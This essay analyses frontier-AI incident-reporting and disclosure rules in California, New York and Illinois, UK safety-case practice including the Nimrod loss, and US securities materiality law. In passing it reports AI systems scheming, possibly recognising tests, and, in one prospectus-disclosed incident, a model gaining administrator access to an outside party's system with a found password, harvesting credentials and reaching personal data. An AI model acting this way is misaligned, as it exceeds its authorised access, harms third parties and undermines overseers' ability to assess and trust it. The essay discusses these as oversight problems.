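California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting rules are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer that declares it will follow the designated federal rules complies with California's incident-reporting section as long as it follows them. If it breaks them, it also violates California law. The federal rules need not require any report to California, so a developer could satisfy the state's requirement with a report that California never receives. This goes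 further than the European reference clause, but it applies only to incident reporting, not to frameworks, transparency reports or summaries of internal risk.

### How New York dropped "omissions"

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act), as enacted in December 2025, prohibited large developers from knowingly making "false or materially misleading statements or omissions" in or regarding the documents it required (AGORA, *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)*, 2025). In March 2026 the state replaced the entire article. The new text, in the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, prohibits a "materially false or misleading statement" in the same terms as California's law, with the same good-faith exception, but does not mention omissions. The codified version, in the Legislature's *Transparency requirements* (2026), confirms the change and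 gives an effective date of 1 January 2027.

How much New York gave up depends on how one reads the old wording. "False or materially misleading" seems to describe the omissions as well as the statements, so the first version probably punished an omission only if it was materially misleading. Many omissions mislead by distorting something else in the document, and the new wording still covers these half-truths.

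Suppose a developer runs six tests and accurately describes the five that went well, without claiming that there were only five. Under the first version, the Attorney General could have argued that leaving out the sixth was a misleading omission. The Attorney General now has to find a statement that is misleading without the sixth test, such as a claim that the model performed safely in testing. If there is no such statement, the state could argue that the transparency report does not comply because it does not properly summarise the results. Both arguments could work, but the old wording was simpler to apply.

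The replacement is stricter in two respects. The first version covered only what a developer did "knowingly", but a developer must now have been both honest and reasonable. The new ban also covers any statement about catastrophic risk, including one made in an interview, not just statements in or about the required documents.

The first version gave officials more evidence for checking a developer's account. Developers had to keep records of their tests and results in enough detail for third parties to repeat the tests. On request, they had to show the Attorney General their safety protocol with only the redactions that federal law required. The definition of a safety incident also included a critical failure of technical controls that gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The April monitoring fault might have met that definition, but it probably doesn't meet the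 replacement, which uses California's list. The New York State Legislature's *Violations* (2026) sets maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million and $30 million in the first version.

Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with* California's law suggests that the amendment could make it easier for large developers to comply in several states at once. This would benefit companies that would otherwise write similar reports to different standards. The drawback is that New York no longer has an express rule on omissions.

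### What New York asks for beyond California's list

New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. Developers send these reports and their quarterly summaries of internal risk to an office within the state's Department of Financial Services. A developer that wants a different schedule for the summaries needs the office's agreement.

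Of the three state laws, New York's also has the clearest rule on duplicate reports. As in California, the office may accept compliance with equivalent federal rules on incident reporting. The developer then doesn't have to write a separate report for the state, but it must send the office a copy of each federal report at the same time as it sends the original to federal authorities.

The New York State Legislature's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) forbids a large developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, a separate filing that identifies the company, its offices, its main owners and three people whom officials can contact. None of these details concerns how a model behaves, although the office prescribes the form and may ask for more. The developer must renew the statement every two years, or earlier if the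 model changes hands or the information changes materially. Failing to file, or failing to correct false information, can cost the developer $1,000 a day.

The office may also consider adding reporting requirements by regulation. The Act's examples are information from after a critical incident and copies of developers' frameworks. New York could use this power to require the follow-up reports that the Act leaves optional, or to make rules for citing earlier filings.

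### The Illinois audits

Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports that Illinois Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 and that it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Most of its disclosure provisions are familiar, including the transparency report, the ban on misleading statements and the exclusion for hazardous information that is already public. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* adds a requirement that large developers provide the summaries in their transparency reports in a machine-readable format, to make their claims easier to verify. These developers must file a disclosure statement from 2027 and publish a framework from 2028.

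The important addition in Illinois SB 315 is an annual audit, also from 2028. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires independent audits of compliance. The developer pays the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the findings, and neither party may have a financial interest in the other.

The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. To protect its secrets, the developer may require the auditor to read these materials on the developer's premises and take no copies. The auditor then reports on whether the developer has substantially complied, describes any material deviations, assesses the developer's internal controls, and explains what information it reviewed.

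Letting an auditor read the full test record makes it harder for a developer to leave out a bad result. For example, if the record shows six tests, the auditor can notice that the transparency report summarises only five. However, the audit checks compliance, and the auditor need not decide whether the model is safe enough. If a developer follows its own framework but the framework sets a lax threshold, the audit may find nothing wrong.

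The state may see less than the auditor does. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. Both can ask for access to the report itself, but the developer may still make the usual redactions, including for trade secrets. Officials would have to rely on the auditor's judgement about any passages they can't read. The Act exempts unredacted audit reports in the state's possession from public records requests, which suggests that legislators expected officials to receive some.

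Illinois also defers to federal rules more than the other two states do. A developer can satisfy the whole Act, not just its incident reporting requirements, by following a designated federal regime that requires substantially equivalent audits and incident reports. The Act does not require the developer to send Illinois copies of what it files under that regime, so the state might have less information about a developer that chooses this route.

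The penalties come from the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The bill's duties would apply in addition to those under other laws. The table compares the three laws where they differ.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 |
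| Time to report an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| What following equivalent federal rules can satisfy | Incident reporting | Incident reporting, with copies to the state | The whole Act |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

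### Proposals in Congress and Illinois

With no federal AI law, state officials have little to designate as equivalent. Anthropic has drafted a federal bill that would instead replace much of the state reporting. In October it confirmed that it was circulating the draft among members of Congress, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. On 5 November, Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) described it as an early, private draft and one of several competing proposals. The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers* reported that the company declined to say how widely it had pitched the draft or how lawmakers had received it.

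Anthropic's draft bill would require developers to have safety frameworks, publish transparency reports on new models and report critical safety incidents to the Department of Commerce, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. Independent evaluators registered with the department would periodically assess the developers and their models. If they found an imminent risk of a listed kind, they would have to tell the department within 72 hours of completing the assessment. The evaluators would report these findings directly, so the developer could not leave them out. The duty would not cover worrying findings that fall short of an imminent risk.

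The bill would deal with duplicate reporting by overriding state rules, including those on public risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting, according to Business Today. A developer could then file one incident report with the Department of Commerce instead of similar reports with three states. Published accounts of the draft mention no rule for citing or omitting information that the department already has. This gap would matter as soon as a developer reported on a second model.

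Anthropic would have to comply with its own bill, so its support for disclosure carries some weight, but it would also benefit from answering to fewer regulators. CNA reported that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a competing bill that House members introduced in the summer.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill introduced in the state Senate in February 2026 and separate from SB 315, would shield developers from liability for critical harms they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, as long as they published a safety protocol and a transparency report. A developer could also meet the publication requirements by making a suitable agreement with a federal agency, or by agreeing to be bound by the European Union's safety and security requirements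 under Article 56 of the EU AI Act, which covers codes of practice. Illinois could therefore treat a developer's commitment to the European rules as sufficient without ever receiving its Model Report.

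## The view that a safety case must be complete in itself

The laws and bills described so far spread a developer's account of its model over several documents, some of which a given official may never receive. The leading view in safety engineering is that the safety case should be complete in itself. Taken strictly, this view would rule out even an exact reference to an earlier filing. Few engineers interpret it that strictly, and UK nuclear inspectors accept references if the main report makes sense by itself.

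### Why one missing fact can matter so much

Suppose a developer runs 100 tests and gives a regulator only 99 of the results. If the developer makes no argument from them, the regulator just knows slightly less. But if the developer uses them to argue that its model is safe enough, the missing result may be the one that disproves the argument. The regulator could confirm that the other 99 are accurate and still reach the wrong conclusion.

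An argument can also fail because it relies on something its author never states. A developer might show that its model refuses dangerous requests in English and conclude that the model is ready for worldwide release, without saying why it expects the same refusals in Korean. Feakins and colleagues found a similar gap in a published template for AI safety cases, where the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks rests directly on evidence, with no argument connecting the two. A careful reviewer can notice that kind of gap, but can't tell from the safety case that the model failed a test in Korean if the developer left out the result.

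The developer bears the burden of proof, but this helps only with gaps the reviewer can see. If the developer may leave out whatever it considers unimportant or already known, the reviewer has to trust the judgement of the party that gains most from approval.

A complete safety case also puts the facts in one place. A developer that has to report a bad result next to the claim it threatens must either answer the result or weaken the claim. If the result appears only in an earlier filing, the developer does not have to do either, and the teams that wrote the two documents may each assume that the other dealt with it. A reviewer who has to piece the argument together from several filings is doing part of the developer's job, and may get it wrong.

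### Defeaters

A defeater is evidence that would overturn a claim. Safety engineers have adopted the philosopher John Pollock's distinction between rebutting defeaters, which show that a claim is false, and undercutting defeaters, which show that the evidence for a claim does not support it.

Suppose a chatbot has two safeguards against helping users make a nerve agent. The developer has trained the model to refuse, but it complies in one attempt in 100. A separate filter reads each answer before the user sees it, but misses one harmful answer in 100. The developer multiplies these rates and claims that one attempt in 10,000 will succeed. Its acceptance criterion is one in 5,000, so it concludes that the chatbot is safe enough.

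The multiplication is valid only if the filter catches harmful answers that get past the model's training as reliably as it catches harmful answers in general. Suppose the developer ran one more test, in which testers split each request into innocent-looking pieces. The model still failed to refuse in one attempt in 100, but the filter missed 60% of the harmful answers that resulted. For users who split their requests this way, the success rate is 0.01 × 0.6 = 0.006, or 60 attempts in 10,000, which is 30 times the acceptance criterion.

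If the developer leaves this test out, both failure rates in its safety case are still accurate, and a reviewer could repeat the two reported tests and get the same results. But the missing test undercuts the step of multiplying the rates together. A rebutting defeater, such as usage logs showing that one real attempt in 1,000 had succeeded, would challenge the conclusion more directly.

The developer may have responded to the failed test, perhaps by retraining the filter so that the trick no longer works. On the self-contained view, it must still report the failure, the fix and the new test, so that the reviewer can judge whether the fix works in general or only against the wording the testers used.

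No developer can list everything that might defeat a claim, so a workable duty would probably cover the defeaters it found and those that a reasonably careful search would have found. This view still requires judgements of materiality, since someone must decide whether a marginal result threatens a claim. But those judgements are narrower, because the developer asks whether a result bears on a specific claim it has written down rather than whether an official would find the result important.

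### What UK nuclear inspectors expect

The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) licenses nuclear sites, and its licence conditions require an "adequate" safety case for any operation that may affect safety. ONR's *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022) told inspectors to expect a safety case to be "accurate, objective and demonstrably complete for its intended purpose". To meet this standard, an operator had to identify hazards by a thorough and systematic process and document every option it considered for reducing risk, including those it rejected.

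ONR replaced that guide in June with *Safety cases* (2026), which keeps essentially the same standards but adds that operators should be open about any use of AI in producing a safety case. A complete case covers all activities, modes of operation, faults and hazards, along with the safety measures and legal requirements that apply to them.

ONR also expects operators to identify the weaknesses in their own designs and arguments. The 2022 guide suggested doing this in the summary or main conclusions, because an unbalanced case can mislead the people who rely on it to make decisions. The new guide lists a "good news culture" and putting off easily fixed problems to an action plan with uncertain dates among the symptoms of a poor case. By this standard, the chatbot developer should describe its failed filter test in the summary, where a senior manager would see it.

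However, ONR does not want everything in one document. It uses "safety case" to mean all the documentation that demonstrates safety. The top document is usually an overall safety report, which should be "meaningful if read in isolation" and direct readers to the rest. More detailed arguments come below it, followed by analysis, test data and operating records. An operator may refer to documents it wrote to meet other legal requirements, and ONR counts repeating them needlessly as another symptom of a poor case.

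Under this guidance, an AI developer could probably cite a March test report in its September safety case if it explained in the top-level report what the test found and why it mattered. A bare reference to an important result would not be enough, because someone reading only the top-level report would not learn about the problem. But ONR tells its inspectors to judge a case on the available information wherever it appears, so an inspector who found the result could still take it into account.

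### The Nimrod safety case

UK defence practice starts from the definition of a safety case that the UK AI Safety Institute later borrowed. For military aircraft, the Military Aviation Authority's manual *MASSC Issue 3* sets out five facets of a safety case: the operating context, the management of hazards, compliance with regulations, confidence in the case itself, and an effective system for managing air safety. Its chapter on common pitfalls draws on a safety case that failed.

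The Royal Air Force had flown the Nimrod, a maritime patrol aircraft, since 1969. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire in mid-air on a routine mission over Helmand Province in Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to the nuclear industry (Haddon-Cave, 2017), calls it the biggest loss of British service personnel in a single incident since the Falklands War. Leaking fuel had ignited on an exposed hot-air pipe, and enemy fire played no part. Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’*, a consultancy's summary of the investigation, gives an overflow as the likely source of the fuel and traces the underlying design flaws to 1969, 1979 and 1989.

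Charles Haddon-Cave, then a barrister and later a judge, led an independent inquiry into the loss. His report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), examines the safety case that BAE Systems, the aircraft's manufacturer, and the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod team prepared between 2001 and 2005. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* puts its cost at £400,000. Preparing the safety case should have revealed the fire hazard, which had existed for decades.

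The inquiry's executive summary, available in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, describes BAE Systems' part of the work as riddled with errors. The company had left 40% of the hazards "Open", meaning unresolved, and 30% "Unclassified", meaning it had not rated their risk. These groups overlapped, and Hazard H73, the risk of a catastrophic fire from the hot-air pipe, was in both.

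BAE Systems handed over its work at meetings in 2004. Haddon-Cave found that it gave the Nimrod team and the team's independent adviser, QinetiQ, the misleading impression that it had completed the task properly and that they could sign it off. He also found that it deliberately did not tell its customer the scale of the hazards it had left open and unclassified. Handing over a safety case as finished implies that the hazards in it have been dealt with, so this was a half-truth. BAE Systems could have given the number of open hazards in one line on the first page.

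The gaps were visible to anyone who studied BAE Systems' reports, so the customer could also have discovered them for itself. Haddon-Cave criticised both the Nimrod team and QinetiQ for failing to read the reports properly before accepting the work. The team later rated H73 as "Tolerable". Fuller documents might not have helped people who weren't reading the ones they had, but a prominent statement in the summary or at the meetings would have been harder to miss. In the certification of Boeing's 737 MAX, too, people had a document but didn't grasp what mattered in it.

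In November 2004, while the safety case was still being prepared, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227. The rupture was a defeater for any claim that the ducts were safe, and Haddon-Cave thought it should have been a "wake up call". According to Army Technology, the head of the Nimrod team accepted at the inquest that the hazard assessment, which could have identified the fault, contained mistakes.

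Haddon-Cave concluded that XV230 would not have been lost if the safety case had been prepared with proper skill, care and attention. In its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009), BAE Systems acknowledged failings in how it had applied its own procedures, accepted full responsibility for them and apologised.

### Length and layers

Haddon-Cave complained that many safety cases were already too long, repetitive and full of impenetrable detail, sometimes because consultants wanted to justify their invoices. These safety cases gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. The full Nimrod safety case was accessible from only one computer terminal, at a BAE Systems site in Chadderton, and operators at the Nimrod's base in Scotland did not know that the original version existed.

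He proposed that safety cases should be succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and "document-lite". Home-grown means the people who run and maintain the system help write the case, instead of leaving it to outside consultants.

Length was already a problem in safety cases other than the Nimrod's. Wilson, Kelly and McDermid observed in *Safety Case Development* that safety cases were growing larger and more expensive as systems became more complex and certification standards more demanding. Frontier AI will probably make this worse, because developers release new versions often.

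The usual reply is to keep the top-level argument short and put the evidence in layers beneath it, as in ONR's guidance. The Ministry of Defence likewise distinguishes the safety case from the safety case report, which a project reissues when it revises the case. The chatbot developer could set out its main claims, reasons and known defeaters in perhaps 20 pages, with references to the full test records. A reviewer could then follow the whole argument in an afternoon and check the records where something looked doubtful.

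Layering makes it easier to hide a defeater, though. Tim Kelly, a safety engineer at the University of York, warned about safety cases that claim every identified hazard has been acceptably mitigated but cite a hazard log that does not fully support the claim. An AI developer could likewise write "all safeguards passed testing" and cite an appendix in which one of them failed. The top-level document therefore has to state the exceptions itself. Because the developer still chooses what that document includes, someone independent should periodically compare it with the records. Illinois could use its annual audits for this.

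### Confirmation bias

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, raised a problem in 2011 that better layout cannot fix. She argued that asking people to show that a system is safe invites confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports one's beliefs and discount the rest. Engineers who set out to prove that a chatbot is safe may choose tests it is likely to pass, explain away odd results, and stop looking once the argument seems convincing. They might therefore never run the most important test, and a duty to disclose every result would not make them run it.

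The Nimrod inquiry gives this objection some support. Haddon-Cave described poor safety cases as self-fulfilling prophecies, written to argue that an aircraft is safe when they should examine what might make it unsafe. He recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases". According to slides from the MAA (2014), the government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations but rejected this one. Some AI researchers have since suggested reviewing risk cases alongside safety cases. Feakins and colleagues object that the risk case was meant to replace the safety case, and that the defence authorities had already considered and rejected it.

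A new name would probably have changed little. Assigning some people to attack the argument would help more. Kelly noted that developing a safety case and challenging its assumptions take different skills, and that the skills needed to challenge it are too often missing. A regulator could also require developers to search for defeaters and record what they found, so that a safety case listing none would look suspicious.

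It is uncertain whether such measures work. *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?*, by Habli and colleagues, still asks which research methods could feasibly show that safety cases do what people need. But Leveson's objection is not a good reason to let developers disclose less. A company that wants to release its model has the same motive to interpret evidence favourably in a Model Report or a system card as in a safety case, and a shorter account makes outsiders less likely to notice what the company failed to test.

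### Applying the view to frontier AI

Feakins and colleagues argue that AI researchers have taken up the term "safety case" without enough of the engineering practice behind it. They object mainly that most proposals consider a model only at release, when the developer argues that it is safe because tests found nothing seriously wrong. Aerospace engineers consider an engine safe because of decisions made throughout its design to reduce the chance of harm. Testing is only one step in that process, and they would not accept an engine as safe on test results alone.

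On this view, a complete safety case also covers what the developer did before and after the tests. Feakins and colleagues give the example of a model that could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The ability comes from the model's training data, which is too large for the developer to remove everything dangerous. The developer trains the model to refuse, finds that this is imperfect, and adds another safeguard. It then documents the risk that remains, called the residual risk, and a named risk owner decides whether to accept it. A test report at the end might give only the final refusal rate, which would not show the reviewer which safeguard contributed most to that rate.

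Summaries can easily omit residual risk because the improvement sounds more impressive. For example, OpenAI and the evaluator Apollo Research reported that a training method could cut a model's rate of scheming, or covertly pursuing its own aims, from over 10% to under 1%. Feakins and colleagues point out that the remaining scheming may be part of the residual risk that the developer accepts. A safety case that mentioned only the reduction would leave out the remaining rate, which the decision depends on.

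They also oppose writing separate safety cases for separate stages, such as the first phase of training, because decisions at one stage affect the risks at the next. OpenAI's separate reviews before internal deployment and external release might attract the same criticism. ONR, by contrast, lets a nuclear operator produce a different safety case for each stage of a plant's life, as long as each builds on the last and carries its assumptions forward. Under the same rule, an AI developer's safety case for release would have to address any bad results from internal deployment, even if the reviewer already had the earlier case.

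Feakins and colleagues sketch their own argument as a diagram. The top-level claim is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. Below it are two hazards, help with weapons and deceptive alignment (in which a model behaves well while hiding different aims), each with arguments about development, deployment and monitoring after release. The evidence boxes cite data and results but do not include them. A reader can therefore follow the whole argument on one page but has to look elsewhere to check it, much as in ONR's layered structure.

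The sketch covers only two hazards because it is an illustration. A developer writing a real safety case would have to decide how many to include, though Feakins and colleagues leave open who should decide if a regulator will evaluate the case. They mention sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, as something that could cause psychological harm without being catastrophic. A safety case could address every known defeater about weapons and deception without mentioning sycophancy. Whether that case is complete depends on which harms the regulator's decision covers.

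## The view that only material facts must be disclosed, as in securities law

Even a complete safety case leaves out most of what a developer knows. A developer may record thousands of test results for one model, most of which have little bearing on whether it is safe enough. US securities law generally limits what companies must tell investors to material facts. Judges have defended this limit as a protection for investors, who are likely to miss the few facts that matter if they receive everything.

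Letting developers leave out immaterial results can help reviewers a lot, even if developers make some honest mistakes about which results matter. Suppose a developer has 2,000 test results, of which ten bear on the decision, and a reviewer has time to check 200. A reviewer who receives all 2,000 and can't tell which ones matter will check about one of the ten. If the developer first cuts the list to 200 and wrongly discards two of the ten, the reviewer will check the other eight. But a developer that wants approval might deliberately discard the two worst results, and the reviewer would then approve the model based on the eight milder ones.

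A materiality filter also affects how companies write their disclosures. If investors could sue over any omitted fact that might interest someone, a company's lawyers would disclose everything, and nobody would have to decide what was important.

### The reasonable shareholder

The Supreme Court set the basic test in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976). National Industries had bought 34% of TSC and wanted to acquire the whole business. Northway, a shareholder, complained that the document TSC sent out before shareholders voted on the deal omitted facts about how much control National already had. A lower court had treated a fact as material if a reasonable shareholder "might" consider it important.

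The Supreme Court thought this standard was too low. Justice Thurgood Marshall warned that managers who feared being sued would bury shareholders "in an avalanche of trivial information". Under the Court's test, a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important in deciding how to vote. The Court also put this as a substantial likelihood that the fact would have significantly altered the "total mix" of information available.

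Under the total mix test, whether a fact is material depends partly on what the reader already knows. TSC had told shareholders that National held a 34% stake and had nominated five of its ten directors, but not that one of the five chaired the board. The Court held that, given what shareholders already knew, the missing fact was not so obviously important that a judge could rule for Northway without a trial. Similarly, a failed cyberattack test adds little to a safety case that already reports 60 similar failures, but a great deal to one that reports none.

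### Probability times magnitude

Many important facts concern events that may never happen. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), Basic publicly denied three times that it was in merger talks while it was talking to Combustion Engineering. Shareholders who sold before the merger announcement said the denials had cost them money. Some courts had held that merger talks were immaterial until the companies agreed on a price and structure.

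The Supreme Court rejected that fixed point. It held that whether an uncertain event is material depends on balancing the probability that it will happen against its expected magnitude, in light of the company's activity as a whole. For a merger, signs of high probability include board resolutions and instructions to investment bankers, and magnitude depends on the size of the companies and the premium on offer.

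For example, a company's shares might trade at $40, a price that reflects no expectation of a merger. If a buyer offered $60 and the deal went through, shareholders would gain $20 a share.

| Stage of the talks | Probability of a merger | Expected gain per share | Gain as a share of the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| One phone call between executives | 1% | $0.20 | 0.5% |
| The board has hired a bank and is negotiating | 20% | $4 | 10% |
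| The companies have agreed on a price | 80% | $16 | 40% |

The phone call is probably immaterial, but the negotiation is almost certainly material, even though the merger will most likely fall through. The Court did not tell companies to do this multiplication literally, and it set no percentage at which a fact becomes material. The result also depends on which company's shareholders are making the decision. If the target has 100 million shares, the premium totals $2 billion, which is half the target's value but only 0.2% of the value of a buyer worth $1 trillion.

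Basic's mistake was denying the merger talks. The Court noted that silence is misleading only if the company has a duty to speak, so Basic could have answered "no comment" even if the talks were material.

### No numerical cut-offs

Companies have often asked for a number below which they can safely ignore a fact. In *Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano* (2011), Matrixx made a cold remedy called Zicam, which brought in about 70% of its sales. Three medical professionals and researchers had told the company about more than ten patients who lost their sense of smell after using Zicam. Matrixx told investors to expect strong growth and did not mention the patients. When shareholders sued, Matrixx argued that the reports were too few to be statistically significant and so could not be material.

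The Court unanimously disagreed. Doctors and drug regulators often act on evidence that falls short of statistical significance, so a reasonable investor might too. A report that someone fell ill after taking a medicine would not usually be material on its own, and judges have to consider the report's source, content and context.

This reasoning applies well to AI testing. If a model crosses a red line in one of forty runs, that run proves the model can do the dangerous thing. A developer might call the result inconclusive because the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from below 0.1% to about 13%, but further runs would only show how often the model does it.

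Accountants had a rule of thumb that an error of less than 5% in a financial figure was presumed immaterial. The staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, accepted this rule as a first step in *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999), but said that relying on it alone had no basis in law or in the accounting literature. A small error can be material if it turns a loss into a profit, hides a failure to meet analysts' expectations, or affects whether the company complies with a loan agreement or a regulation.

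Suppose a bank can demand repayment of a loan if a company earns less than $100 million in a year. The company earns $99.5 million but reports $100.2 million. The error is only 0.7%, but it hides the bank's right to demand repayment. Similarly, a small change in a model matters a great deal if it takes the model past a safety limit.

The bulletin also told companies to consider small errors together as well as separately. If a developer left out ten test results that each added one in a hundred million to the estimated annual risk, together they would add one in ten million, which is the entire limit in Buhl and colleagues' sketch.

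### Silence and opinions

*Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024) concerned a company that stored fuel oil. A coming international limit on sulphur in shipping fuel threatened demand for one of the main products it stored. SEC rules required companies to discuss known trends of this kind, but Macquarie did not mention the limit. Its share price fell about 41% after it revealed that customers were using less of its storage.

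Investors sued under Rule 10b-5(b), part of the SEC's general rule against securities fraud. The Supreme Court held unanimously that the provision covers half-truths but not pure omissions. Even when SEC rules require a company to disclose a fact, investors can sue under this provision only if omitting the fact made something the company did say misleading. The SEC can still take action itself. Investors can also sue separately over a registration statement, the filing a company makes before selling shares to the public. Congress made companies liable for omitting a material fact that the rules required in that filing, even if the omission made nothing else misleading.

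An opinion can also be a half-truth. In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), a pharmacy company had written in its registration statement that it believed its contracts were lawful, and the government later sued over some of them. The Court held that a sincere opinion is not a false statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. But readers assume that an opinion has some reasonable basis, so an opinion can mislead if the speaker leaves out facts that conflict with that assumption. Justice Elena Kagan gave the example of a company that declares its conduct lawful without consulting a lawyer.

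The *Omnicare* rule fits safety cases closely because "this model is safe enough" is an opinion. Under that rule, the statement would be misleading if a developer made it after skipping the tests any reader would expect, or against the advice of its own head of safety.

The Court added that investors don't expect every fact to support an opinion. If six senior lawyers approve a contract and one junior lawyer has doubts, the company doesn't necessarily have to mention the doubts. A safety regulator should probably be stricter. The junior member of a safety team may have run the test that failed, and OpenAI's guidelines for safety documentation call for recording dissents.

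### What investors already know

Securities law has several rules about information that is already available, and most of them depend on how markets work. A company selling shares to the public for the first time normally uses a long form, Form S-1. Large companies that have filed their reports on time for a year have traditionally been able to use a short one, Form S-3, which incorporates their latest annual report and later filings by reference. They describe only material changes they have not already reported. The SEC justified this by arguing that analysts read the filings of widely followed companies, so the share price already reflects what is in them. An investor who never opens the annual report still benefits from other people having read it, but a safety regulator has no equivalent of the share price.

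Rule 12b-23 sets out how a company may incorporate information by reference in its regular reports, and a parallel rule covers share offerings. At the point where the new report calls for the information, the company must identify the earlier document and where the information appears in it. The rule bars references that would make the disclosure "incomplete, unclear, or confusing", for example when a company cites a second document that itself relies on a third.

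Rule 12b-23 is stricter than the clause on references in the EU Code of Practice, which does not require developers to give the location of the cited information or address references to documents that themselves refer to other documents. Under a rule like 12b-23, a developer could not cite a March report for a test result if that report only referred to a January report for the result.

A company accused of misleading investors can also argue that the market already knew the truth, which lawyers call the "truth on the market" defence. In a 1989 case against Apple, a federal appeals court rejected most claims about the launch of the Lisa computer because the press had widely reported the risks. It let one claim go ahead, about Apple's announcement that a new disk drive had been through extensive testing. Apple's internal tests were finding the drive slow and unreliable, and the press had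 not reported those tests. The court required the truth to have reached investors with enough intensity and credibility to counterbalance the misleading impression, which a footnote in a little-read filing would rarely do.

Another appeals court explained in *Kas v. Financial General Bankshares* (1986) that disclosure can also be inadequate when a company hides a fact in a long document, or scatters related facts so that a reasonable shareholder would not see what they mean together. Under SEC rules adopted in 2020, a company whose discussion of its risks takes more than 15 pages must add a summary of no more than two pages.

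None of these rules lets a company withhold information from investors just because the SEC already has it. SEC staff often review a draft registration statement in private and ask for changes, as National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026) describes. Investors can't see what the staff learn that way, so it can't form part of the total mix of information.

### What Anthropic has told investors

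Anthropic now has a public prospectus, the part of a registration statement that a company gives to investors. It submitted a confidential draft on 1 June and filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) publicly on 26 October. Its shares began trading on 19 November, after an offering that raised $81.3 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*.

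OpenAI appears to have no public prospectus. It filed a confidential draft in June, but said publicly that it had not settled on timing and that going public might "be a while" (Eadicicco and Duffy, *OpenAI files for IPO*, 2026). By the end of September, Sam Altman had signalled that the company would not go ahead amid mounting safety risks (Los Angeles Times, *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing*, 2026).

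Anthropic's prospectus describes safety incidents in some detail. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*, four models reached real computer systems during cybersecurity tests because an error had left the test environment connected to the internet. The sessions lasted between 10 and 34 hours. In one of them, an early version of a model working on an impossible task found a stored password, used it to gain administrator access to an outside party's system, collected more credentials, changed settings and accessed someone's personal data.

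Anthropic wrote that it had notified everyone affected and had found no evidence that the models were trying to evade human oversight or coordinate with each other. It also disclosed that it had delayed the first stage of training for a new model by more than a month to better protect the model's weights from theft.

NDTV calls the test failures "previously undisclosed". That seems at least partly wrong, because CNA noted in September that Anthropic had already reported Claude models hacking into three companies during cybersecurity tests. NDTV gives the number of models and CNA gives the number of companies, so they may well be describing the same events. If so, Anthropic repeated to investors something it had already made public, which is the cautious choice for a company that investors can sue over omissions.

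An investor had to read quite far to find the incidents. Diario Popular's *Anthropic advirtió el peligro de su IA* places them on page 48 and the training delay on page 52, in a risk section that starts on page 26. That section takes up 93 of 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's filing, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. A court would be unlikely to find that the incidents were hidden, since reporters found them at once. But 93 pages of risks is hard to reconcile with the theory that a materiality filter keeps documents short. Companies disclose many risks because omitting one can lead to a lawsuit, while including a trivial one rarely does.

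thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, describes such filings as mostly repetitious boilerplate, although the important parts still repay attention. He also thinks Anthropic played down the danger, mentioning existential risk only briefly and treating alignment (getting models to act as their developers intend) as a fairly ordinary problem. Anthropic did make some frank admissions. In an earlier draft, quoted by Wang and Soni (2026) in *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing*, it said that models' possible awareness of being tested creates "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". That undercuts the evidence for almost any safety claim based on tests. The draft did not disclose how much Anthropic spends on safety research.

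Anthropic also updated its account before it sold any shares, adding in a 2 November amendment that it "may imminently meet" its own policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026).

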